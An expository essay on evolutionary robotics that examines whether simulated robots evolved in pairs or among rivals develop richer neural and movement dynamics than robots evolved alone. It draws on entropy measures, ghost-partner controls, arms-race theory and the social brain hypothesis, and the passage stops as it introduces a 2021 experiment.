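# Do robots evolved among other agents behave more richly than robots evolved alone?

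## The question and how it can be tested

In evolutionary robotics, a computer produces robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, by repeated selection and random variation. The field took shape in the early 1990s. Engineers use it to find designs they would not have thought of, and some researchers use it to study how behaviour arises. These researchers have also used it to explore an old suspicion that intelligence grows out of dealing with other minds. Biologists cannot rerun primate evolution with each animal living alone, but researchers can evolve the same simulated robot twice, once alone and once among others, and compare the two.

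Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison on a very small scale in *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*. Their simulated robot is a disc on an empty plane, with two motors, two sound sensors and a sound emitter. Its controller is a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN) with two neurons, which feed back on one another and change smoothly over time. In the isolation condition, the disc moves about alone and hears nothing, because it cannot hear itself. In the other condition, it shares the plane with a second disc, and each hears the other. Robots in both conditions were evolved for high neural entropy, a measure of how evenly a controller's activity spreads over its possible states. Those evolved in pairs scored higher. Whether their behaviour was also richer depends on what "richer" means, and whether company caused the difference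 depends on what counts as company and what else differed between the conditions.

### Bodies and generations

The disc is an embodied agent: it has a body, simulated or physical, whose movements change what it senses next. When the disc turns, the sound grows louder in one sensor and fainter in the other. A program that labels photographs is not embodied, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, divide the design of an embodied agent into the controlling brain, the body and the task environment. A partner is part of the environment, so a clean test of a partner's effect changes only the environment.

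Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe a solitary robot that makes a good first example of how a controller evolves. It has two wheels and eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other, and it has to drive round a looping maze without hitting the walls. Its genome is a string of bits that sets the strength of each connection between the sensors and the wheels. A run starts from a population of 80 genomes with random values. One generation then goes like this:

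1. Evaluate: each genome controls a robot in the maze and receives a fitness, the score that decides which agents leave copies.
2. Select: the genomes with the highest fitness become parents.
3. Copy: the computer fills the next generation with copies of the parents, usually pairing them and exchanging some of their parts.
4. Mutate: random changes alter a few characters in the copies.

The new population then goes through the same steps. The details vary a good deal between studies. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) evolved discs like the ones above. They kept the top 4 per cent of 96 candidates (about four) unchanged and made all the others by mutating and recombining those few. They repeated this 2,000 times.

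In the maze, most robots were driving without collisions in under 100 generations. The best of them drove with the six-sensor side in front, although the fitness function favoured neither direction. They also settled at about half their top speed. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, and the robots hit the walls when the experimenters forced them to go faster. All of this evolved in a static maze with no other agents, so robots evolved alone can be a strong baseline for comparison.

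Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, points out that these systems model artificial selection, and likens the process to animal husbandry. The experimenter decides what counts as fitness. When robots selected for neural entropy reach more of it in pairs than alone, the result suggests that a partner makes high entropy easier to reach. It doesn't show whether high entropy would be useful to a population under natural selection.

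In some systems, the robots carry out selection themselves, without an external breeder. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews work in which robots in a shared arena exchange genomes when they meet and choose among the ones they have received. An isolation condition is hard to define in these systems because a robot that meets no others receives no genomes.

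### Learning within a lifetime

Reinforcement learning adjusts one agent's behaviour by trial and error to gain more reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes it as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. A learning algorithm then updates the agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions. In plain evolution, by contrast, a robot's connection strengths stay the same throughout its trial and change only between generations.

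Some experiments nest learning inside evolution. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) evolves the bodies of simulated soft robots in an outer loop, and each robot learns in an inner loop. In the reinforcement-learning version, each robot gets 50 episodes of 500 time steps, and the algorithm updates the robot's controller every fifth step, while the robot is still moving.

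The training method can itself change how varied the behaviour looks. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) compared a popular evolutionary algorithm with a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. The evolutionary algorithm varies the controller's parameters and judges a whole episode by its total score, while the reinforcement learning algorithm varies single actions and estimates which of them led to the reward. On the Atari games Centipede and Breakout, the evolved players moved to one spot and stayed there, while the players trained by reinforcement ranged across the screen. Staying still was the better strategy in Centipede but the worse one in Breakout. All the players in both games played alone. A study that compared a solitary evolved robot with a team trained by reinforcement could therefore find a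 large difference caused by the training method rather than by the team.

Giving both methods the same reward does not make the comparison fair either. Milano and Nolfi found that evolved hopping and walking robots stood still to collect a bonus for staying upright, whereas the reinforcement learner fell over without that bonus. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (2019) had already concluded that each class of algorithm needs a reward function suited to it. Comparing robots produced by the same method is therefore a safer way to test the effect of other agents.

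### Four kinds of company

In a well-known developmental psychology experiment, two-month-old infants played with their mothers over live video. When the experimenters replaced the live video with a recording of the mother's earlier behaviour, the infants became upset, though the face and voice were the same. Based on this experiment, *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese, 2020) sets out a scale of coupling for robots. Coupling is two-way with a live partner, one-way with a recording, and absent when an agent is alone. The robotic version of the recording is the ghost partner, a replay of another agent's behaviour that does not respond to the agent being tested.

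Two-way coupling covers two cases that are worth separating, because a live partner may or may not be changing its own ways.

| Situation | What the other does | What this adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing is there | |
| Beside an object or a ghost partner | Supplies input but never responds | Something to sense |
| Beside a fixed agent | Responds by a rule that stays the same | Mutual influence |
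| Beside adapting agents | Responds by a rule that evolves or learns | A problem that keeps changing |

Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate the last step with rock-paper-scissors. A learner facing a player who always chooses rock only needs to discover paper. If the other player is also learning, the best reply changes every time that player does. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point formally. Methods built for a single agent are sufficient when the other agents do not learn, but the best response keeps changing when an opponent adapts. The survey also separates slow adaptation from abrupt change. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is fixed if it is a frozen earlier version and adaptive if it is a copy that updates along with the learner.

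The partner's connection strengths are fixed during each trial but change over generations. In the 2020 experiments, a single genome held the parameters of both discs, so each disc evolved beside a partner that was also evolving. The paired condition therefore differs from the isolation condition by all three steps of the table at once. The ghost partner helps to separate the first step from the other two. Separating the second from the third would require a live partner whose controller stays frozen throughout evolution, and none of the study's four conditions has one.

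### What "richer" can mean

Neural entropy is the easiest measure to compute, and it requires no judgement about what a robot is doing. But it describes the controller, and higher neural entropy may not come with more varied behaviour. In the 2020 study, robots that evolved beside a ghost partner had higher neural entropy than interacting pairs but less varied movement.

Another approach is to count distinct strategies. Floreano and Keller illustrate six forms of pursuit and evasion from a single simulated run of predators and prey. Such a count depends on when an observer considers two chases different. Old strategies may also return, so a long list does not necessarily mean that the predators or prey improved. Researchers have therefore had to devise separate tests of progress against opponents.

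Success on new tasks is probably closest to what people mean by intelligence. To test it, the experimenter puts the evolved robot in an arena, or against an opponent, that played no part in its evolution. Controller size is a less reliable sign. If living among other agents is more demanding, evolution might favour larger controllers where it can add neurons. But in *Shrunken Social Brains?* two-neuron robots evolved in pairs did not differ significantly in neural entropy from three-neuron robots evolved alone, which suggests that interacting with a partner can also make up for having fewer neurons.

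Because so many of the robot studies rely on entropy, its definition matters. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of time a system spends in one of its states, and the sum runs over all the states. Logarithms to base 2 give H in bits. For a controller with four possible states, A, B, C and D, H is 0 if it always stays in A and 1 bit if it divides its time equally between A and B. If it spends half its time in A, a quarter in B and an eighth in each of C and D, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Equal time in all four states gives the maximum of 2 bits.

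A controller that picks among the four states at random, each equally often, also scores 2 bits. So does one that repeats A, B, C, D in order forever, because the formula uses only the share of time spent in each state and ignores the sequence. Physicists had the same problem when they tried to define complexity. *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* starts from a perfect crystal, which is ordered, and an ideal gas, which is disordered. Both are simple, but the gas has high entropy, so high entropy alone does not show that a system is complex.

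Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that entropy is highest for a uniform distribution. They defend the measure partly by arguing that, in biological systems, more varied neural responses can carry more information about incoming stimuli. The design of the robots also supports its use. The equations of a CTRNN contain no random term, so a disc cannot raise its score by generating noise, and any variety must come from its own dynamics or its surroundings. The objection that entropy ignores sequence still stands. For movement, the 2020 study used a measure that responds to order, calculated from the robot's heading over time. The researchers had first tried scoring pictures of the robots' tracks, but abandoned this because the results were inconsistent.

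### What a fair comparison holds equal

Winfield recommends keeping all but one of the subsystems of an evolutionary experiment fixed. To test the effect of other agents, the solitary and social robots would therefore need the same body, controller size, sensory input, task and amount of experience. Body and controller size are easy to match in simulation.

Sensory input is harder to control for. A robot alone on an empty plane receives no signal, so it lacks stimulation as well as company. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues criticized the original comparison for this in 2020, and to address it they evolved some robots beside a ghost partner from the start.

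The choice of task also complicates the comparison, because many social tasks have no solitary equivalent. A robot alone cannot flee from a predator or help to push a heavy object. Experimenters can choose a goal that makes sense in both settings, such as neural entropy, or give both kinds of robot the same test after they have evolved.

Equal numbers of generations do not guarantee equal experience. In the 2020 study, a solitary disc had 30 parameters to evolve and a pair had 60, which makes the pair's search harder. But the researchers ran the paired condition 100 times and the isolation condition ten times, then compared movement in the ten best runs of each. This favours the pairs, because it compares their top tenth with all of the solitary robots. The comparison of neural entropy does not have this flaw, because it used all 100 pairs.

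Even a fair experiment has to specify whether it measures the robots while they interact or alone. Evolving with a partner might give a robot abilities that it keeps when the partner is gone, or the richer behavior might exist only during the interaction. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) describes robots with a single neuron each, whose activity settles down in isolation but oscillates without ever quite repeating when two of them interact. Candadai and colleagues found that robots evolved in pairs had higher neural entropy than robots evolved alone when measured during interaction, but lower entropy when their sensors were switched off.

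## Arguments that company makes agents more capable, and arguments against

Most arguments for company start from the claim that an agent alone in an unchanging world runs out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of the board game Go. One player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player obstructs the first by adding a white stone after each black one, the result is a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

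So a second player can make a simple task hard. According to the arguments for company, companions that evolve or learn also keep making the task harder, in ways that build ability. These arguments differ on what the companions contribute, so different observations would count against each one.

### Arms races

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage, such as predators, can change the selection pressure on another, such as their prey, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. This is a case of co-evolution, in which each agent's fitness depends on other agents that are also evolving. If each lineage adapts to the other, the result can be an arms race, in which each side's improvements force the other to improve.

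The argument depends on a contrast between living enemies and the physical environment, which Dawkins and Krebs draw in a passage reproduced in the blog post *101. Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle* (2013). A lineage that adapted only to its physical environment would track random changes in climate, so each change in the lineage would be as likely to reverse as to continue. Living enemies push it in a consistent direction because they respond to each improvement with one of their own. If robots evolved against evolving opponents lost their gains as often as robots evolved in randomly changing weather, that would count against this premise.

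Dawkins and Krebs did not suggest that most evolution is an arms race, and they listed several possible outcomes when a race does occur. One side may die out or reach its optimum. Both may settle into a shared local optimum, as flowers and bees have, or the race may cycle forever. They also thought that species competing at the same thing would usually diverge rather than escalate.

A race may also press much harder on one side. A rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner, so Dawkins and Krebs expected selection to be stronger on prey. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put this "life–dinner principle" into a mathematical model. They found that selection is stronger on the prey only when

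b < (ap)² × (Ny / Nx) × (μy / μx)

Here b is the predators' sensitivity to starvation, a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, and p is the share of attacks that succeed. Ny and Nx are the numbers of predators and prey, and μy and μx are their death rates from other causes. If each predator attacks once per unit of time, half the attacks succeed, and μy and μx are equal, then the threshold for b is 0.25 when there are as many predators as prey. With ten prey to each predator, it falls to 0.025, because each prey animal meets a predator less often. If b is 0.1, selection is therefore stronger on the prey at equal numbers and stronger on the predators at ten to one.

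If one side is under weak selection, it may hardly change, so its opponents face something close to a fixed agent. Experimenters who evolve predator and prey robots choose the population sizes and the rules for scoring fitness, so they partly decide how even the arms race will be.

### Social life as the main demand on intellect

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, started from a puzzle about apes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

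1. Natural selection does not maintain abilities far beyond what an animal's life requires.
2. Apes show impressive creative reasoning in the laboratory, but they don't seem to need it to feed themselves.
3. Life in a complex group does require it.
4. The chief role of creative intellect is therefore to hold society together.

Humphrey based the second premise partly on two months of watching gorillas, which had plentiful food and few predators. He also cited a researcher who tried to fish for termites as chimpanzees do. The researcher could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to put it, and had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee.

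Humphrey compared social life to chess, where each move allows several replies and a player has to plan for a branching tree of possibilities. The evidence the player relies on is ambiguous and soon out of date, partly because the player's own actions change the situation. Humphrey thought Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived.

Humphrey also proposed a feedback loop. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, so a heritable trait that helps it outwit them will spread, and the animal's descendants will face cleverer rivals. He expected the process to stop when social disputes took up too much time, because an animal that socializes all morning must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon.

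The social brain hypothesis, now most closely associated with the psychologist Robin Dunbar, is the claim that large brains evolved mainly to meet the demands of social life. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), Dunbar and Shultz object to versions based on rivalry alone, because animals would have little reason to stay in a group whose members mainly exploit one another. They argue that the difficulty is keeping a stable, bonded group together despite drawbacks such as competition for food, extra travel and stress that reduces female fertility. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), Dunbar argues that larger groups select for larger brains, which then select for a diet that can fuel them. A third version emphasizes learning from others. To test all three versions, an experimenter would need to give robots different kinds of partner: rivals, teammates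 and demonstrators.

Critics question whether social life leads to general intelligence. *The importance of the altricial – precocial spectrum for social complexity in mammals and birds* suggests that a complex social life may require better pattern recognition rather than the special cognitive skills researchers usually assume. Acedo-Carmona and Gomila, in *A Critical Review of Dunbar's Social Brain Hypothesis*, object that the hypothesis relies on linear relations between traits and neglects the mental capacities that make human social life possible. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* points out that the social hypothesis and its ecological rival both use whole-brain volume as a measure of general ability.

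Humphrey said that if his view is right, intelligence should rise with social complexity across species. He named wolves (social but perhaps not clever enough) and orang-utans (clever but not very social) as apparent exceptions. He also called for a laboratory test of social skill in which the problem keeps changing, partly because of what the subject does. The subject's partner could be a computer-controlled "social robot". He expected this test to measure high-level intelligence too, so robots that evolved together and could handle each other but nothing else would be evidence against his view.

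### Autocurricula

Leibo and colleagues describe a more general process, which applies to learning as well as evolution. An autocurriculum is a sequence of ever-new problems that agents set for one another by adapting. Suppose one simulated robot is learning to chase and another to escape:

1. The chaser can barely steer, so the runner learns to escape by driving straight ahead at full speed.
2. The chaser now gains most by learning to cut the runner off, and eventually it does.
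3. Driving straight stops working, although the runner's body and controller are the same as before. The runner now gains most by learning to turn.
4. The runner's turns make the chaser's old route useless, so the chaser has to learn to anticipate them.

When robots evolve against each other, their problems get harder as their opponents improve, so the difficulty stays close to what each robot can manage without anyone grading the problems. A beginner who trained only against a champion would lose every time and get no signal about which moves were better.

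A robot being chased must learn both that it should dodge and which wheel movements produce a dodge. Leibo and colleagues call these the strategic choice and the implementation policy. When an opponent changes its strategy, the robot has a new movement problem to solve and a reason to explore. An agent learning alone can get stuck on a fairly good solution because every small change lowers its score. If an opponent makes that solution fail, the agent loses less by trying something else. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", because the agent finds new behaviour by following whatever now scores best.

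Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, restate the argument in terms of data. Agents learn better from larger and richer data. Reinforcement learners produce their own data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world they settle into repeating the same actions and stop producing new data. Other agents keep changing what each learner experiences. The researchers conclude that interacting agents could produce "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates openings for the next. They acknowledge that the multi-agent algorithms of the time did not achieve this. They propose combining competition for resources, arms races, social relationships and culture that accumulates over generations, because each has only partly succeeded on its own. Their claim about lone agents would be contradicted by one that kept finding new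 behaviour in a small, fixed world. A population that stagnated despite having all these mechanisms would cast doubt on their proposal.

In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper also argue for evolving agents together. Artificial selection can select only for what the experimenter specifies, and nobody understands intelligence well enough to write it down as a fitness function. They therefore want natural selection, in a world where agents reproduce and kill one another without an external score. For evolution to keep advancing, they argue, something in the environment must evolve too, and other agents are the "most obvious" candidate.

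In Channon and Damper's simulated world, Geb, the first successful species always turned in circles while fighting and reproducing. In one run, they describe rebels that evolved to turn towards these circling agents, hold their direction and attack. The rebels' behaviour solved a problem that the first species had created. Channon and Damper could not interpret later behaviour well enough to tell whether new kinds kept appearing. Their claim about lasting novelty would fail if new behaviour stopped appearing while the agents went on evolving, but testing this requires a way to recognize new behaviour.

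### A moving target can erase what agents have learned

An autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, once a population learns to beat rock with paper, scissors becomes the best move, and then rock does again. Leibo and colleagues warn that agents may repeat the same challenges indefinitely, even if their exact movements differ each time. Forgetting has a similar effect, because an old strategy can return if a new generation can no longer beat it.

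Fitness scores may not distinguish cycling from real progress. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the Red Queen hypothesis as the claim that species must keep evolving to survive against their evolving enemies, while their average fitness stays the same. Predators that catch half their prey in every generation may be improving as fast as the prey or repeating earlier strategies. The optimistic arguments require global progress, meaning improvement against all possible opponents, including those never met.

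To limit forgetting in self-play, researchers usually train agents against a large and varied set of earlier versions as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues add that some forgetting is harmless. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, rediscovered several standard human sequences and later dropped some of them for new variations. Leibo and colleagues also expect games with a huge number of possible strategies, such as Go and chess, to leave more room for new discoveries than small games.

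Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are less hopeful about two-player zero-sum contests. As players become more skilled, the useful strategies narrow to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the players stop encountering anything new. The researchers look instead to larger groups with mixed interests. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, for example, successful subpopulations grow and crowd their own habitat until their members have to find other ways to live. Dawkins and Krebs saw divergence as a reason why some arms races do not escalate, but here it leads to new behaviour.

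New problems are not enough to make agents more capable if the agents lose their solutions. Leibo and colleagues believe that autocurricula, in which agents keep creating new problems for each other, occur throughout the animal kingdom, and that humans escaped the cycles of finding and losing solutions because of their exceptionally long cultural memory. If they are right, robots evolved among other agents may also need some store of past opponents or solutions before their abilities can accumulate.

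### Groups can reward free-riding

When agents share a benefit, each may do best by letting others do the work. On a common pasture, each herder keeps the whole gain from grazing more animals but bears only part of the damage, and one herder holding back would not save the grass. Robots that divide their reward equally have the same problem, because a robot that stands still receives as much as one that works. Learning from others creates a related problem, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note, because imitators can outcompete innovators when innovation takes a lot of effort. Innovation then declines, and eventually there is less worth copying.

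Leibo and colleagues reply that free-riding itself creates new problems. A group can punish members who take too much, but punishing them is a burden each member would rather leave to someone else. If the group appoints guards, someone has to watch the guards. Each solution creates another dilemma, and the dilemmas may grow in scope and complexity. In a 2018 simulation by some of the same researchers, certain agents learned to punish those who overused a shared resource.

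The later steps of this ladder are more speculative, and Leibo and colleagues list formalizing and testing it among their open questions. In their reply, they also shift the claim from individuals to groups, crediting achievements such as the moon landings to communities rather than single people. A well-policed group of robots could likewise achieve more than a solitary robot even if each member, tested alone, were no more capable than the solitary one.

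### Dependable partners can make individual ability unnecessary

Cooperation can also reduce the abilities each member needs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who argue for the social path, describe this pattern at several scales. Mitochondria came to depend on the genes of the cell around them, and the specialized castes of social insects have reduced brains. A simple unit is also easier for the group to control than a clever one, which may use its abilities against it. Humphrey similarly noted that chimpanzees that can copy good feeding techniques may have less need to invent than neighbouring baboons do.

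The replies depend on the kind of group. Humphrey thought that long childhoods and mixed generations, which make copying possible, also produce quarrels that demand intelligence. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that human societies have so far avoided becoming like insect colonies because people move freely between overlapping groups, and language lets them specialize without merging into a single organism. Cooperation may also shift ability toward social tasks rather than remove it. *The importance of the altricial – precocial spectrum* reports that marmosets and tamarins, which raise their young cooperatively, outperform their closest relatives on social tasks but not on non-social ones.

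Company could therefore raise or lower an agent's individual ability, depending on whether its partners are rivals, temporary allies or permanent helpers. An experiment with only one kind of partner can't show how company affects ability in general.

### The physical world may supply enough novelty

Another objection is that other agents are unnecessary. According to the ecological brain hypothesis, large brains evolved because efficient foraging requires mental representations. *Why big brains?* gives the usual reasons, which are that a forager has to track where and when food is available and that a larger home range makes navigation more complicated. Physical surroundings also keep varying. If selection favors a general ability to cope with variety, a sufficiently varied world could produce capable agents without company.

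Random changes in the surroundings can also push steadily towards flexibility, which answers part of Dawkins and Krebs's case. Suppose the climate alternates between cold and warm. Selection for thin fur in warm periods cancels selection for thick fur in cold ones, but selection for the ability to grow thick fur when it is cold continues throughout. An arms race might still push further, because opponents can evolve to be harder to predict once an animal has learned to predict them, whereas the weather does not respond.

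Humphrey replied that trial and error and imitation solve most practical problems, so intelligence beyond what these require adds little. Dunbar and Shultz add that most primate species show no foraging innovations, although their brains vary greatly in size. They think clever foraging is more likely to have helped supply the energy for large brains than to have caused them to evolve.

Leibo and colleagues argued in 2019 that the labour of building varied environments was holding back research on artificial agents. But software can do some of this work. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite POET, an algorithm from the same year that keeps generating new environments together with agents that solve them. These environments change along with the agents but are not agents themselves. If robots trained this way gained as much as robots trained with rival agents, the benefit would seem to come from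 a problem that adapts to the learner, and other agents would be only one way to provide it.

In animals, social challenges can rarely be separated cleanly from environmental ones. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found that the combined social and foraging challenges of group life increase with group size. A primate in a larger group therefore tends to face both kinds of difficulty at once. With simulated robots, an experimenter can add companions without changing the terrain, or make the terrain harder for a robot that lives alone.

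## Pairs of simulated robots evolved together or alone

Candadai and colleagues kept the physical surroundings constant by leaving them almost empty. Their comparison of paired and solitary discs is the most direct test so far of whether having a partner makes a robot's behavior richer, although the solitary disc lacks both a partner and sound.

### The robot and its controller

The disc's two sound sensors sit 90 degrees apart on its front edge. The average of the two motor outputs sets its speed, and the difference between them makes it turn. Reséndiz Benhumea (2021) describes a replication of the model in *On the relationship between neural complexity and sociality*. The partner's sound fades with distance and as it passes through the listener's own body, which reduces it to as little as a tenth of its strength. A sensor on the far side therefore receives much less sound than one facing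 the source. A robot has no other information about where its partner is. It can vary the loudness of its own signal.

Two interneurons sit between the sensors and the motors. They form the CTRNN, and each of them obeys this equation:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Σₛ wᵢₛ oₛ

- yᵢ is the internal state of neuron i, and dyᵢ/dt is the rate at which that state changes.
- τᵢ is the neuron's time constant. A larger value makes the neuron slower.
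- −yᵢ is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero.
- wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The first sum runs over both interneurons, because each one also feeds back on itself.
- θⱼ is the bias of neuron j, which shifts the level at which it becomes active.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) is the output of neuron j.
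- oₛ is the output of sensor s, and wᵢₛ is the strength of its connection to neuron i. The second sum runs over the two sensors.

Suppose the two sums add up to a constant 3 and τ is 2. If a neuron's state is 1, it rises at a rate of (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 per unit of time, then slows as it approaches 3 and settles there. In an interacting robot, changes in the other neuron and the sounds keep changing the sums, so the resting point moves before the neuron's state reaches it.

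Evolution sets 20 numbers for each robot, 14 of which are connection strengths. The other six are a gain (a multiplier) and a bias for the sensors, a time constant and a bias for the interneurons, and a gain and a bias for the motors and emitter. The components within each layer share these six values.

### What changed when a partner was present

Candadai and colleagues ran evolution 100 times with pairs and 100 times with solitary robots, and kept the best solution from each run. Each run started with 96 random solutions and lasted 500 generations. Fitness was neural entropy. In the replication, the researchers divided each neuron's output range into 100 steps, which gives a grid of 10,000 cells, and calculated entropy from the share of time the network spent in each cell. They scaled it so that 1 means equal time in every cell.

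The pairs reached significantly higher entropy than the solitary robots (p < 0.005). The best pairs moved towards and away from each other in a coordinated pattern, and the other runs produced similar behaviour. The fitness function did not reward the robots for approaching each other, and a pair could have drifted apart and behaved like two solitary robots.

Because selection rewarded entropy directly, the result shows how far evolution could raise entropy in each setting. It doesn't show that pairs become more complex when selection is for something else. *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, an earlier study, provides some evidence on that because it selected robots for finding each other by sound. The researchers began with three interneurons per robot and removed two, one at a time. To their surprise, evolution still found robots that could do the task with one interneuron each. The neural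 activity of these pairs was irregular even though selection didn't reward irregularity. However, the study evolved no solitary robots for comparison, and finding a partner is itself a social task.

Selection explains fairly well why robots evolved in pairs had lower entropy than solitary ones once their sensors were off. A solitary robot could score only by producing varied activity from its own two neurons, whereas a paired robot did not have to. Reséndiz Benhumea examined the networks of the best pairs in the replication, holding the input fixed at its value from the end of a trial. Each network had a single resting point and would have settled there. Their varied activity came from the partner's sounds, which kept shifting the resting point.

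So the higher entropy depended on continued interaction, and an experimenter who tested these robots only in isolation would have concluded that evolving together reduces complexity.

### Why two neurons need something outside them

The state of two neurons is a pair of numbers, so we can draw it as a point on a plane. With no input, the CTRNN equation gives each point exactly one direction in which to move, so the path can never cross itself. The path also stays within a bounded region, because the neurons' outputs stay between 0 and 1 and the leak pulls their states back.

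Apart from rare borderline cases, a path that continues forever on a limited flat surface without crossing itself must approach either a single point or a closed loop (the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem). In the first case the network settles, and in the second it repeats the same cycle forever. With a third neuron, the network's state moves through a volume and its path can pass over or under itself, so activity that never repeats becomes possible.

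Candadai and colleagues recorded aperiodic activity in robots with two neurons each, which a two-neuron network cannot produce without input. They explain it by treating two robots that hear each other as one larger system. Seven quantities describe this system at any moment: the four neuron states, the distance between the robots, and the direction of each robot relative to the other's heading. A plot of one robot's two neurons is a two-dimensional projection of a path through this larger space, so it can cross itself.

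But any input that varies over time lifts the theorem's restriction, whether it comes from a live partner or a recording. Even a loudspeaker fixed to the plane would be enough in principle, because its distance and direction from the robot would change as the robot moved, adding two quantities to the two neuron states. A stationary sound source would be the simplest alternative to a partner, but none of the studies evolved robots beside one. In their 2020 paper, Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues mention a partner that stays still and place it somewhere between a recording and no partner.

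### Replacing the partner with a recording

Candadai and colleagues tested whether the robots needed a partner that responded to them or only a complicated sound. In their example pair, the two robots had entropies of 0.7568 and 0.8763 when they interacted. When the researchers replaced one robot with a "ghost partner", a recording of its movements from the earlier trial, the live robot's entropy dropped to 0.4712.

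An entropy of 0.7568 is equivalent to a network dividing its time equally among about 1,060 of the grid's 10,000 cells, and 0.8763 is equivalent to about 3,200 cells. The entropy with the ghost is equivalent to about 77 cells. Entropy also fell for most of the other robots when they were paired with a ghost, and it tended to fall more for those that had scored highest with a live partner.

The simulation contains no randomness during a trial. If the live robot had started from its original position beside a recording of its partner, it would have repeated its half of the original trial exactly. The same rich activity is therefore possible beside a ghost if the starting conditions match exactly. In the replication, the researchers started the live robot at a different angle to prevent such an exact repeat. A live partner seems to help because it also changes course when the starting positions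 change, so the two can return to their pattern.

The robots came to depend more on a partner's response as they evolved. Reséndiz Benhumea describes ghost tests on the best pairs at twelve points between the first generation and the 2,000th. Entropy with a ghost was highest up to about the 50th generation and then declined, while entropy with a live partner stayed higher. In a second version of the model, where every neuron, sensor and motor could have its own settings, the decline began after about 500 generations. Each curve comes from the best run only.

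The robots in this ghost test had never met an unresponsive partner before, so they may have lost entropy simply because they had evolved for different conditions. In their 2020 study, Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues avoided this problem by evolving some robots beside a ghost from the start. They also gave every robot a third interneuron, so that solitary robots would no longer face the two-neuron limit.

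| Partner during evolution | Partner in the test | Neural entropy | Variety of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Live | Higher than alone | Higher than alone |
| Live | Ghost | Lower than when evolved with a ghost | Higher than alone |
| Ghost | Ghost | Highest of the four | Higher than alone, lower than with a live partner |
| None | None | Lower than with a live partner or when evolved with a ghost | Lowest of the four |

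The ghost-evolved robots had high neural entropy, which suggests that high entropy does not require a partner that responds. The 2019 ghost tests showed that certain robots had come to depend on their partner's responses, but robots that evolved without responses reached high entropy another way.

The ghost condition had some advantages, however. Evolution had to raise the entropy of one robot rather than the average of two, with half as many parameters to adjust. Every run also used the same four recordings in every generation, so the robots could adapt to those particular sounds, and the researchers did not test them with new ones. The recordings came from the best interacting pair, so the supposedly non-social stimulus was itself a product of social interaction. A sound source that followed an arbitrary path would have been a cleaner control.

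The robots' movement had higher sample entropy with a live partner. Sample entropy is low when similar stretches of a record tend to continue in similar ways, as they do when a robot drives in circles. Evolution did not select for it, so it is better evidence of richer behaviour than neural entropy is. The example robot wove a complicated track with a live partner but drove in circles beside a ghost. However, the live pairs were the best ten of 100 runs, which gave them an advantage. The statistical test also treated each robot's four trials as separate data points, giving nearly 160 observations from about 40 robots, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

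The solitary robots remained the least complex even with three neurons. The researchers conclude that a more powerful brain without input cannot reach high complexity, but their ten runs show only that evolution did not find a way. Three neurons can in principle produce chaotic activity without input, but in these robots all three had to share one time constant and one bias, which may have made such activity harder to reach. In the replication, the researchers loosened the equivalent restriction for paired robots with two neurons each, and those networks still had a single resting point. They did not loosen it for solitary robots.

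### Two neurons with company and three without

In 2021, Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues evolved robots with two or three interneurons, either alone or in pairs, with ten runs of 2,000 generations for each of the four combinations. The shrinking brains of some social species had prompted them to ask whether a partner could make up for a missing neuron.

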